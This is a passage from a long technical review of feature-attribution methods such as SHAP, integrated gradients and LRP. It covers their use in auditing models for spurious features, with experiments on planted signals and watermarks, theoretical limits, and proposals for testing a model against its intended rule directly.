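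In another version, only the articles in the second half of a review depended on the label, so those in the first half were irrelevant. Each group made up only about 4% of the words, but over 11 training runs the relevant articles received 12.0% of the attention on average and the irrelevant ones 12.6%, so an auditor would have suspected both groups about equally.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the chosen attribution method before any real audit, by training a model that must use a known feature and checking whether the method finds it. This gives some idea of what the method can detect, but only for features that someone has thought of planting.

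### When the auditor does not know what to look for

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three signals in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a small text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. Each signal marked one class.

Unlike Zhou and colleagues, they left the original labels in place and measured each model's reliance on the signal directly. They added the signal to pictures the model had not assigned to the marked class and counted how often the model switched to that class. They called a model spurious if it switched more than 85% of the time and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal.

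They compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the integrated gradients results for the tag.

| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model's heatmap of a tagged picture, with a map of the tag alone | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Normal model's heatmap of a tagged picture, with a map of the tag alone | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
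| Spurious and normal models' heatmaps of an untagged picture | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The first row measures detection, and the second measures false alarms. The two rows are almost equal for the dogs, so the heatmaps highlighted the tag about as strongly when the model ignored it as when the model used it. With the plain gradient, the normal model's dog heatmaps resembled the tag slightly more than the spurious model's did (0.76 against 0.71). The blurred background was harder to detect, and none of the methods reliably revealed that a model was using it.

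The last row represents an auditor who has no tagged pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert this auditor to the problem. But by their own guide, similarities between 0.2 and 0.4 are weak, so the two models' heatmaps did differ. The difference is hard to interpret without knowing how much the heatmaps of two normal models would differ.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told some participants which kinds of spurious signal to look for.

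| Explanation provided | Normal model, not warned | Spurious model, not warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The table shows median ratings. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, while TCAV measures how sensitive a model is to a concept that the user names. Heatmaps made people less willing to recommend the spurious model, but the median rating fell only to the middle of the scale, even among people who had been warned. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores tended to reject the model.

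### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that Adebayo and colleagues' similarity measures are difficult to interpret. To show this, they created artificial heatmaps for an ideal explanation method, which highlighted exactly what each model used, and a useless one, which produced random noise. On pictures without the planted signal, the similarity between the spurious and normal models' heatmaps was 0.991 for the ideal method and 0.996 for the useless one, so the measure barely distinguished the two methods.

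They instead proposed testing whether a classifier can learn to recognise a spurious model from its heatmaps. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean networks on pictures of simple shapes. They trained the classifier on heatmaps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on heatmaps from the other 30. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the percentage of integrated-gradients heatmaps that the classifier assigned to the correct kind of network. "Unrelated pictures" neither contain the signal nor belong to the class it marked.

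| Planted signal | dSprites, all pictures | dSprites, unrelated pictures | 3dshapes, all pictures | 3dshapes, unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9 | 59.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Stripe | 83.1 | 68.9 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Noise | 71.7 | 61.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |

On the 3dshapes pictures, the classifier was nearly perfect even when the signal was absent and a person could see nothing unusual in the heatmap. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps often contain information about spurious features that people cannot perceive.

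However, an auditor could rarely use this information. The classifier had learned from 70 networks that relied on the same signal and 70 that did not. To train such a classifier, the auditor would need to know the signal already, and could then test the model for it directly. The scores measure how much information the heatmaps contain when the reader has many examples to compare, not how well anyone could find a signal that is new to them.

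### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether a highlighted watermark shows that a model has learned to use it, as many people had concluded from the horse classifier. They suspected that a watermark might score highly simply because it stands out.

One study used 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs to make three versions of a dataset. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped predict the class. In the balanced version, half of each class had the watermark, which made it uninformative. The third version had no watermarks. The study trained convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random initializations.

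The table gives each model's AUROC, the probability that it ranks two random pictures, one from each class, in the right order. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training data | Confounded test | Balanced test | No-watermark test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded model's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the label, so the model was clearly relying on it. The balanced model did equally well on all three tests. A useful attribution method should therefore give the watermark different attributions in the two models.

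Clark and colleagues tested five methods: integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (which estimates Shapley values from gradients), deconvolution (which runs a network's operations in reverse) and two variants of LRP. They applied every model to the same test pictures with and without the watermark. For each picture, they divided the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole picture. A ratio of 2 means these pixels received twice the average importance. The following averages are for cats and dogs, with the watermark in a fixed position.

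| Training data | Integrated gradients, watermark present | Integrated gradients, absent | LRP-αβ, watermark present | LRP-αβ, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1.85 | 1.11 | 2.03 | 1.01 |
| Balanced | 1.68 | 1.04 | 1.70 | 0.98 |
| No watermarks | 2.38 | 1.19 | 3.03 | 1.14 |

The watermark received a high score from every model, and the highest from the model trained without watermarks. An edge-detection filter, which does not use a model, gave a ratio of about 1.69 with the watermark and 1.06 without. This is almost the same result that integrated gradients gave for the balanced model.

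To compare the influences on this ratio, Clark and colleagues calculated $R^2$, the share of its variation that a given factor explains.

| Method | Watermark present or absent | Confounded or balanced training | Confounded or no-watermark training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | 26% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% | 7% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | 6% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% | 3% |
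| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% | 10% |

The attribution scores depended far more on whether the test picture had a watermark than on whether the model had learned to treat the watermark as a clue. Clark and colleagues conclude that these scores mainly reflect how much a feature stands out. They recommend re-examining the methods' earlier successes, including in medicine, where a brain lesion may stand out from the surrounding tissue whether or not a model uses it.

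The figures of 2% and 3% make the methods look slightly worse than they are, because they pool pictures with and without the watermark. The large difference between those two groups then counts as variation that training does not explain. Among watermarked pictures alone, whether training was confounded or balanced explains about 11% of the variation for integrated gradients and about 19% for LRP-αβ, going by the means and standard errors that Clark and colleagues report.

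That is still too little to help an auditor with a single picture. With one random watermarked picture per model, the confounded model would have the higher integrated-gradients ratio about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance (assuming roughly normally distributed ratios). Averaged over many pictures, the difference between 1.85 and 1.68 is clear, but an auditor with only one model has no second average to compare. The classifier of Cardozo and colleagues had many models of both kinds to learn from, which helps explain how it could succeed where people failed.

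### Why bright pixels score highly

Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 0 stood for the brightest pixels and 1 for the darkest. The pictures contained the same information and the models were as accurate as before. But the watermark now lowered the ratio in all three kinds of model with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, and in the confounded and balanced models with integrated gradients. Deconvolution still scored watermarked areas higher.

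The baseline probably explains much of this. The software sets it to zero by default, so integrated gradients can give hardly any credit to a pixel whose value is near zero, however strongly the model responds to it. The watermark made pixels brighter, which moved their values away from zero under the normal coding and towards zero under the inverted coding.

A second experiment produced a similar result without any watermark. Clark and colleagues used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. The AUROC of a model trained on these pictures fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness was no longer a clue. Every method except deconvolution gave lightness a higher score in bright pictures and a lower one in dark pictures, regardless of how the model had been trained. Deconvolution did better, because it gave lightness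 extra importance in altered pictures only when the model had learned to use it as a clue.

Clark and colleagues discarded the signs of the scores before averaging them, which limits what the watermark experiment shows. The watermark should usually push the confounded model's output towards "dog", but it should have no consistent direction in the balanced model. Adding up the signed scores of the watermark's pixels might therefore have separated the two models better.

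Some of the high scores for the watermark may be correct. The model trained without watermarks became less accurate on watermarked pictures, so the watermark did affect its output. To find out how much of the attribution was correct, one would have to add the watermark to each picture and measure how much the output changed, which Clark and colleagues do not report.

The results cover one network design, with the attribution methods at their default settings. No reply seems to have been published by October 2026. The results also do not carry over directly to tables of data, which have no edges or bright patches. On the welfare benefit, SHAP mostly ranked the noise features below the relevant ones. However, the baseline has the same effect in a table as in a picture.

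This criticism does not undermine the finding about the horse classifier, because Lapuschkin and colleagues tested it by editing pictures. Their heatmaps for the same picture also differed between the two models, whereas an edge detector would give the same output for both. But the models were of different types, so this does not show that LRP would distinguish two similar networks that had learned different rules.

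### Suppressors

A feature can merit a high attribution score even if it carries no information about the answer by itself. Suppose a scale shows the combined weight of a person and their clothes, and we know the weight of the clothes. We can find the person's weight by subtracting the weight of the clothes from the reading. The weight of the clothes may be unrelated to the person's weight, but we need it to correct the reading. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

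Let $x_1 = s + n$ and $x_2 = n$, where $s$ is the signal the model should predict and $n$ is unrelated noise. The best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which recovers $s$ exactly. Let $s$ and $n$ each be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both features then average zero, so their interventional Shapley values are $x_1$ and $-x_2$.

| Signal | Noise | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
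| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| **Mean absolute score** | | | | | **1** | **1** |

The bars show equal importance for the two features, although $x_2$ alone predicts the signal no better than chance. A model could be right 75% of the time with $x_1$ alone, and always with both. Conditional Shapley values reduce the importance of $x_2$ to 0.25, against 0.75 for $x_1$. The importance of $x_2$ stays above zero because, when $x_1$ is 0, only $x_2$ reveals which signal produced that value.

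A watermark can also be a suppressor. In the balanced pictures, it did not predict the class, but it changed the pixels it covered, so a good model might use it to work out what was underneath.

Clark and colleagues think that, for most practical purposes, an attribution method makes an error when it credits a suppressor. They follow Wilming and colleagues (2022), who argue that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. If a method credits suppressors, an auditor might see a highlighted watermark, conclude that the model had learned a shortcut, and try to fix a model that was handling watermarks well. A scientist looking for the causes of a disease might pursue a measurement unrelated to it.

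The opposing view is that attribution scores describe the model, not the target. Lapuschkin and colleagues define LRP as a division of the model's output among its inputs, without reference to the target. Janzing and colleagues' argument for interventional Shapley values also implies that the credit given to $x_2$ is correct. If $x_2$ rises by 1 and $x_1$ stays the same, the output falls by 1, so a score of zero would misdescribe the model.

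Zhou and colleagues take a position between the two. They accept that a prediction may depend on a feature unrelated to the label, but argue that a method meant to explain a model's performance should give such a feature no credit, because relying on it can only make the model worse. This holds for their example, a white border added to random pictures, but not for a suppressor, which raises accuracy from 75% to 100% in the table.

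The view that scores describe the model is more useful for checking a rationale, because the auditor wants to know what the model uses. Requiring an association with the target would also exclude features that the intended rule needs. In the welfare benefit example, neither patient type nor distance is associated with eligibility on its own, but the rule needs both. Clark and colleagues suggest identifying suppressors by combining a model with separate statistical tests of each feature. These tests would group distance and patient type with $x_2$.

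Their warning about shortcuts still holds. If the task is to recover the signal, then $x_1 - x_2$ is the sound rationale and $x_2$ is a needed feature, even though it looks irrelevant. Someone who has only a list of features that seem related to the answer would wrongly call it spurious. (Bilodeau and colleagues' theorems, which concern attribution scores more generally, also cover the identification of spurious features.)

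### Planted cues in language models

Text is a different test because a spurious cue can be a single ordinary word. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews and trained GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, to classify the reviews as positive or negative. One actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. The names occurred in about 0.3% of the training reviews.

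| Reviews | Name linked to positive reviews | Original name | Name linked to negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% correct | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% correct | 69.9% | 87.4% |

When the planted names occurred in 1% of the training data, the model misclassified every review that contained the wrong name for its class. So a cue can have a large effect on a language model even when it is too rare for an ordinary test set to reveal.

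Eshuijs and colleagues then replaced some of the model's internal values with those from a copy of the review containing a different name and observed how the output changed. They found a few attention heads (components that move information between words) in the model's later layers that reacted to the planted name and pushed the output towards a class before the model had processed the whole review. Transferring only the values along the path through these heads reproduced 57% of the planted name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones.

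They turned this finding into an attribution method that traces the heads' contributions back to individual words, and report that it detects shortcuts effectively. Disabling the heads also reduced the effect of the names without much harm to the rest of the classification. The method suits cues that the model reads from isolated words, such as these names, but this result does not show that it would find a cue spread over a whole text, such as writing style.

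Standard attribution methods have had mixed results on text. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, an earlier study by Bastings and colleagues planted artificial tokens and found that each method's success varied with the type of shortcut and depended heavily on the method's settings. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) combines attributions with tests that alter the text, and describes models that relied too much on names and topical keywords. Nobody had planted those shortcuts, so the tests can confirm the ones they found but can't show how many they missed.

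## What has been proved about the limits of attribution scores

The failures described so far involve particular methods and models, so a better method might avoid them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a limit for a class of methods including SHAP and integrated gradients. The limit concerns the common practice of using a feature's score for one case to infer how the model would respond if that feature changed. As an example, they cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on a measure of patients' survival.

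### Reading a score as a test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the inference as a statistical test of two hypotheses about the model $f$ near the case $x$. For example, the null hypothesis might be that the output stays the same when feature $j$ moves up or down by at most $\delta$, and the alternative that the output rises with the feature. The user sees only the attribution scores. A decision rule $h$ turns them into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. The rule could be as simple as "reject if the score is above 0.1".

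Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ be the set of models for which the null hypothesis is true and $\mathcal{F}_1$ the set for which the alternative is true. Specificity is the probability of accepting the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Bilodeau and colleagues take the lowest value over all the models in each set:

$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \bigl[1 - h(\Phi(f,\mu,x))\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\Phi(f,\mu,x)).$$

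A user who ignores the scores and rejects with a fixed probability $\tau$ has a sensitivity of $\tau$ and a specificity of $1-\tau$, which add up to 1. For a perfect rule, they add up to 2.

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means, as before, that the scores add up to the difference between the output and its baseline average. Linearity means that if a model has no interactions, so that $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, each feature gets the score that its own function $f_j$ would get alone. SHAP meets both conditions, and so do integrated gradients if the model is smooth enough. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof that Sundararajan and colleagues' more general claim of completeness for integrated gradients is false. The theorem covers interventional Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional ones but do not prove it.

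The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, some of the baseline data must lie outside the neighbourhood in question, which is nearly always true. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include models that behave in either of the two ways near the case and are simple and piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption. It fails for linear models, whose scores do determine how they respond.

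Under these conditions, every decision rule satisfies

$$\mathrm{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}(h).$$

No way of reading the scores can therefore guarantee better results than guessing.

### One score, three slopes

The proof uses the fact that the score depends on the model's average output over the baseline data. We can keep the model's behaviour near the case unchanged and adjust its behaviour further away to give the score any value. A model in $\mathcal{F}_0$ and a model in $\mathcal{F}_1$ can therefore have the same score $\phi$. The decision rule rejects both with probability $h(\phi)$, so its specificity is at most $1 - h(\phi)$, its sensitivity is at most $h(\phi)$, and their sum is at most 1.

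An example with one feature shows how this works. Let the case be $x = 0.1$ and let the baseline be spread evenly between −1 and 1. With only one feature, completeness fixes the score at $f(0.1)$ minus the average of $f$. Compare two models:

- Model A always outputs 0. Its average is 0, so the score is 0.
- Model B outputs $x - 0.1$ plus a triangular bump, which climbs from 0 at $x = 0.4$ to 1 at $x = 0.6$ and returns to 0 at $x = 0.8$. Its output at 0.1 is 0. The average of $x - 0.1$ is −0.1. The bump has an area of 0.2 over an interval of length 2, so it adds 0.1 to the average. The average is therefore 0, and so is the score.

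Model A is flat between −0.1 and 0.3, while model B rises steadily over the same range. A user who sees a score of 0 cannot tell which model produced it. Changing the height of the bump gives other scores just as easily. The table lists the height needed for each score, where a negative height means a dip.

| Model near 0.1 | Score 0 | Score +1 | Score −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (0) | 0 | −10 | 10 |
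| Rising ($x - 0.1$) | 1 | −9 | 11 |
| Falling ($0.1 - x$) | −1 | −11 | 9 |

A rising model can have a score of −1, and a falling model can have a score of +1. A model that outputs probabilities cannot have bumps of height 10, but models A and B have no bumps that high. Multiplying their outputs by 0.3 and adding 0.5 puts them between 0.17 and 0.95 and leaves both scores at 0.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to algorithmic recourse, which means advising people what to change to get a better decision, and to testing whether a model responds to a feature that it should ignore. In general, a positive score does not show that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not show that the model is insensitive to the feature.

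The proof assumes that features vary continuously, though Bilodeau and colleagues note that it could be extended to features with more than a few possible values. The extension would cover age, capital and distance in the welfare benefit, but not the yes-no features. It would also not cover the eligibility criteria in the study by Liu and colleagues, which a trial either applies or drops, so the theorem does not strictly apply to their inference. Yes-no features can have misleading scores for a different reason, which Marques-Silva and colleagues have studied.

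### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the networks people train in practice are better behaved than the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five datasets were tabular (wine, credit approval, chess endings, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone) and three were image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For 20 test cases per dataset, they raised and lowered one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs.

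Bilodeau and colleagues used these outputs to determine the true answers to two questions. The recourse question was whether increasing the feature gave a higher average output than decreasing it. The spurious-feature question was whether the output varied more than it did for 80% of a comparison sample. They then tried to predict the answers from the attribution scores, using 40 thresholds. They counted a score above the threshold as a "yes" for recourse, and a score whose absolute value was above the threshold as a "yes" for spurious features.

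SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing for some tasks, but no better in many cases. On images, all the methods performed close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on tabular data were simple enough for a local slope to be a reasonable guide.

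Part of the recourse result comes from reading a score's sign as the direction of the feature's effect, and would appear even with a linear model. In a linear model, such as the lender's formula, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average. This is why below-average debts scored +18 although more debt lowers the result. If cases are spread symmetrically around the average, the sign of the score matches the sign of the weight only half the time. Dividing the score by the distance from the average would recover the weight exactly.

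This may also explain why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average. No case lies below the minimum, so in a linear model the score has the same sign as the weight. Bilodeau and colleagues chose their decision rule because other researchers use scores this way, so their experiment is a fair test of a common practice. However, it underestimates how much information the scores contain.

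The image experiments are also a severe test, because they tested the scores of single pixels while the SHAP software they used hides groups of pixels at a time. Zhou and colleagues altered whole regions of a picture and found that SHAP located the alterations better than chance.

### How far the theorem reaches

A decision rule can fail the theorem's standard because of a few awkward models, even if it works for almost every model anyone would train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add an average-case result for the models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $n$ is at least 2 and $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. They calculate that at $x = 1$ the score and the slope have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of these models if the baseline average of $X^n$ lies between 1/2 and 1.

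But their proof also assumes, without stating it, that the baseline average of $X$ is 0, and the result depends on this. With $n = 2$ and a baseline of two equally likely cases at −0.8 and 0.8, the signs disagree for 31% of the models. With a single baseline case at 0.8, they disagree for only 2%, because the score then measures a small step close to the case being explained.

The theorem also assumes the user has scores for only one case. Bilodeau and colleagues extend it from single features to groups of features, but not to scores from many cases. In the one-feature example, the score at every point is $f(x)$ minus the same average. A dependence plot would therefore have the same shape as the model, and would show model B rising at 0.1.

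A non-zero exact interventional Shapley value proves that the model responds to the feature somewhere, though perhaps not near the case in question, because the value is always 0 for a feature the model never uses. An auditor can therefore use a non-zero score to show that a model uses postcode, after allowing for estimation error and the noise floor.

Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient can distinguish a flat model from a sloping one within a small enough neighbourhood of the case. How small the neighbourhood must be depends on the model, and no single size works for all smooth models, because a model can be flat at the case itself and rise steeply right next to it.

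Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a less favourable conclusion about gradients. They take all the models in a class that make the same prediction for a case, and call an explanation informative if the subset that also shares the explanation is less complex than the full set, measured by how well its members can fit random labels. By this standard, gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, and SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general. Gradients become informative if the user also knows that the model has low slopes and curvature, and SHAP does if the user knows that the tree is shallow. A developer could also vouch that an explanation holds throughout a region around the case.

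Günther and colleagues conclude that if a model is complex, nobody can deduce anything tangible from one of these explanations alone. They doubt that such explanations would satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. But they judge an explanation by whether it simplifies the whole set of remaining models. An explanation that fails this test can still be enough to answer a narrow question, such as whether the model uses postcode anywhere.

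The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues limits what people can infer from the scores of attribution methods that meet a small set of reasonable requirements. Sarpong and Commey misread it as showing that no method can meet those requirements at once, but SHAP is both complete and linear. Sarpong and Commey's own conclusion, that scores have meaning only relative to assumptions such as the choice of baseline, fits the example of models A and B well.

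One possible response is to drop the completeness requirement. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that this requirement is too restrictive. It keeps only linearity and builds a model's attributions from those of simple on-off functions. The theorem does not cover such a method, but that alone does not show that the method's scores reveal how a model responds.

*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that when two features are nearly interchangeable, no ranking of them can be both faithful to each model and stable across models. Equally accurate models may rank the two features in opposite orders, so a faithful ranking has to change from one model to the next. The paper also found that the rankings of correlated features often flip between models. It proposes averaging the attributions over many models, which means giving up a strict order within a group of interchangeable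 features. This limit is a serious problem for scientists who want to know which measurement matters in the world, but less so for an auditor of one model, who needs scores that are faithful to that model and can do without stability across others.

### A logical definition of relevance

Marques-Silva and colleagues object to SHAP on different grounds, starting with the features that guarantee a prediction (for an overview, see Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*). They call a set of features a weak abductive explanation if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. If no feature can be left out without losing the guarantee, the set is an abductive explanation. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation.

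In the pension example, age alone guarantees that a woman of 80 qualifies, so her gender is irrelevant. For a woman of 62, the guarantee requires both age and gender, so both are relevant. Gender nonetheless had a Shapley value of 0.0125 for the woman of 80. Létoffé and colleagues would count even this small score as misleading, because they hold that a feature's score should be zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant.

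The mismatch can be much worse. One of their examples is a model with two yes-no features.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The example is the case (1, 1), with all four combinations of feature values equally likely in the baseline. The output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is not. The expected output is 0.75 with neither feature known, 1 with only feature 1 known, 1.25 with only feature 2 known, and 1 with both known.

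| Order of revealing | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, then feature 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Feature 2, then feature 1 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| **Shapley value** | **0** | **0.25** |

The relevant feature scores 0 because its two contributions cancel. The irrelevant one receives all the attribution because it affects the expected output while feature 1 is still unknown. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), an earlier paper by Marques-Silva and Huang, traces this kind of result to counting every set of features. It argues that explanations should leave some sets out, even though game theory allows any group of players to form a coalition.

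The critics do not want to abandon Shapley values altogether. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, propose to keep them but change the value function, which in their version is

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the example, $v$ is 1 for every set that contains feature 1 and 0 for every other set, so feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. Exact scores of this kind would show whether a model uses a feature. If changing a feature alone ever changes the output, the feature is relevant in that case, so the model never uses a feature that scores 0 in all possible cases.

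The new scores are no better at exposing misuse. Adding a feature to a set can never remove a guarantee, so the scores are never negative and cannot show whether a feature counted for or against an applicant. Patient type and distance each score 1/2 in every case, whether the distance condition is correct or reversed.

They are also hard to compute, so for complex models Létoffé and colleagues check the guarantee only against a sample of cases, which may be the training data. If an applicant's exact capital occurs only once in that data, capital alone would pass as a guarantee of the prediction, even if the network ignored it.

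Létoffé and colleagues compared their software, nuSHAP, with SHAP on 11 datasets, measuring how much the top five features in the two rankings overlapped. The average overlap ranged from 0.00 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for iris flowers, where 1 means identical rankings. They write that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two, which is too strong for the three datasets where the average was 0.5 or higher. The comparison also cannot show which ranking is better, because it has no independent standard of truth.

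### Replies to the logical critique

Nobody outside the group seems to have published a detailed reply by October 2026. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva answer some objections they expect, including that their counterexamples are small artificial classifiers. They respond that exact Shapley values are generally infeasible to compute for the complex classifiers used in practice, and that their first experiments on publicly available classifiers also produced misleading scores. Létoffé and colleagues have since added examples with continuous features and outputs, including a model whose output never changes abruptly.

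A more basic objection is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. Relevance is about what would guarantee this prediction. A Shapley value is about why the prediction differs from the baseline average, and feature 2 in the example does help to explain that difference. On this view, the score of 0.25 is correct, and the mistake is to read it as showing what would change the output. Létoffé and colleagues reply that early work on Shapley explanations interpreted a score of 0 as no importance. Many users still read it that way, as Liu and colleagues did with their trial criteria.

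Both points are reasonable, and together they are reasons not to treat a single score of 0 as proof that a model ignores a feature. They are weaker objections to a bar plot of global importance, which averages the absolute scores over all the cases. In the example's four cases, feature 1 has scores of 0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, so its global importance is 0.25, and an auditor would see that the model uses it.

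Létoffé and colleagues also quote researchers who defend SHAP because it is widely used and has contributed to published discoveries. They reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, and that the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP need to be reassessed. Wide use is weak evidence of rigour, but a discovery that others have confirmed by different methods does not depend on the scores that suggested it.

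### Explanations as sources of hypotheses

SHAP, LIME and similar post-hoc methods explain a model after it has been trained. Mindful Modeler's blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends them against "explainability perfectionism", the view that people should not rely on such methods until someone has defined exactly what they measure. The post accepts many of the criticisms of these methods, but mostly as guidance for future research.

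*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Nick Oh, 2024) accepts that post-hoc explanations are approximations and cites the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues among their problems. Scientists routinely learn from simplified models that they know to be partly false, and Oh argues that post-hoc explanations can be useful in the same way if people acknowledge the simplifications and test the resulting ideas against other evidence.

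Oh's main example is a study by Klein and colleagues, who used machine learning to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreatic tissue. Explanations of their best model highlighted nerve structures and two types of hormone-producing cell, but not the insulin-producing cells that are central to most accounts of the disease. The explanations also led the researchers to measure the distance between fat cells and the islets, which are clusters of hormone-producing cells. After adjusting for age, sex and body-mass index, they found that the islets of people with diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells. This finding is based on the tissue measurements, so it would hold even if the heatmaps described the model badly.

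This use of explanations does not conflict with the theorems, which rule out guarantees, because a source of hypotheses only has to suggest something true often enough to make testing worthwhile. Attribution scores have met this standard in auditing as well as in science. LRP led Lapuschkin and colleagues to test the source tag on the horse pictures. SHAP's low score for distance in the small type A network would have given an auditor a good reason to test the distance condition.

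Oh also replies to two critics. Rudin objects that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model. Oh answers that a model simple enough to understand directly is itself only an approximation of the world. This is a fair reply for someone studying diabetes, but not for someone deciding whether a particular network is fit for use, who needs to understand the network itself. Ghassemi and colleagues warn that people read what they expect into explanations. Oh answers that human experts have the same bias and that science has developed ways to manage it. Those ways consist largely of independent tests, so the reply supports using explanations only where such tests follow.

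Oh limits the defence to scientific uses and assumes that the model approximates the phenomenon well. An auditor looking for an unsound rationale cannot assume this, because it is what the audit is meant to test. Oh also acknowledges relying mainly on one case study and giving no measure of how inaccurate an explanation can be before it stops being useful.

The defence therefore justifies using attribution scores to form scientific hypotheses, find bugs and decide which features to test first, but not approving a model because its scores look right or telling a rejected applicant what to change based on a score alone. In an audit, false reassurance is also a greater risk than a false alarm. A false alarm leads the auditor to run an unnecessary test, while false reassurance usually goes unnoticed because it gives the auditor no reason to run one. The bar plot for the network trained on 50,000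 type A cases gave this kind of false reassurance about the distance condition.

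## Testing the rule directly

The dedicated test sets revealed the fault in the distance condition because they compared the network's decisions with the decisions the rule requires. Steging and colleagues turned this comparison into a general method, and their 2023 version includes a way to repair the model. The method only requires running the model on new cases, so it works for any kind of model:

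1. Write down the intended rule precisely enough for a program to apply it.
2. List the conditions that make up the rule.
3. For each condition, generate cases that meet all the others, vary the features in that condition, and work out the correct answers from the rule.
4. Run the model on these cases.
5. Compare its answers with the correct ones, case by case.
6. If the model fails on a condition, retrain it on cases that depend on that condition and repeat the tests.

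Steging and colleagues start with an ordinary accuracy test and continue only if the model does well on it.

Writing down the rule can itself reveal a problem. Steging and colleagues word the capital limit as "not amounting to more than £3,000", which would admit someone with exactly £3,000, but their formula excludes that person. An auditor has to resolve such discrepancies before testing the limit.

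The cases to generate depend on the kind of condition. The welfare benefit has six kinds of condition, which Steging and colleagues list from easiest to hardest. The last column gives the cases on either side of each limit.

| Condition | Kind of function | Cases to test |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse | feature must be true | spouse, not spouse |
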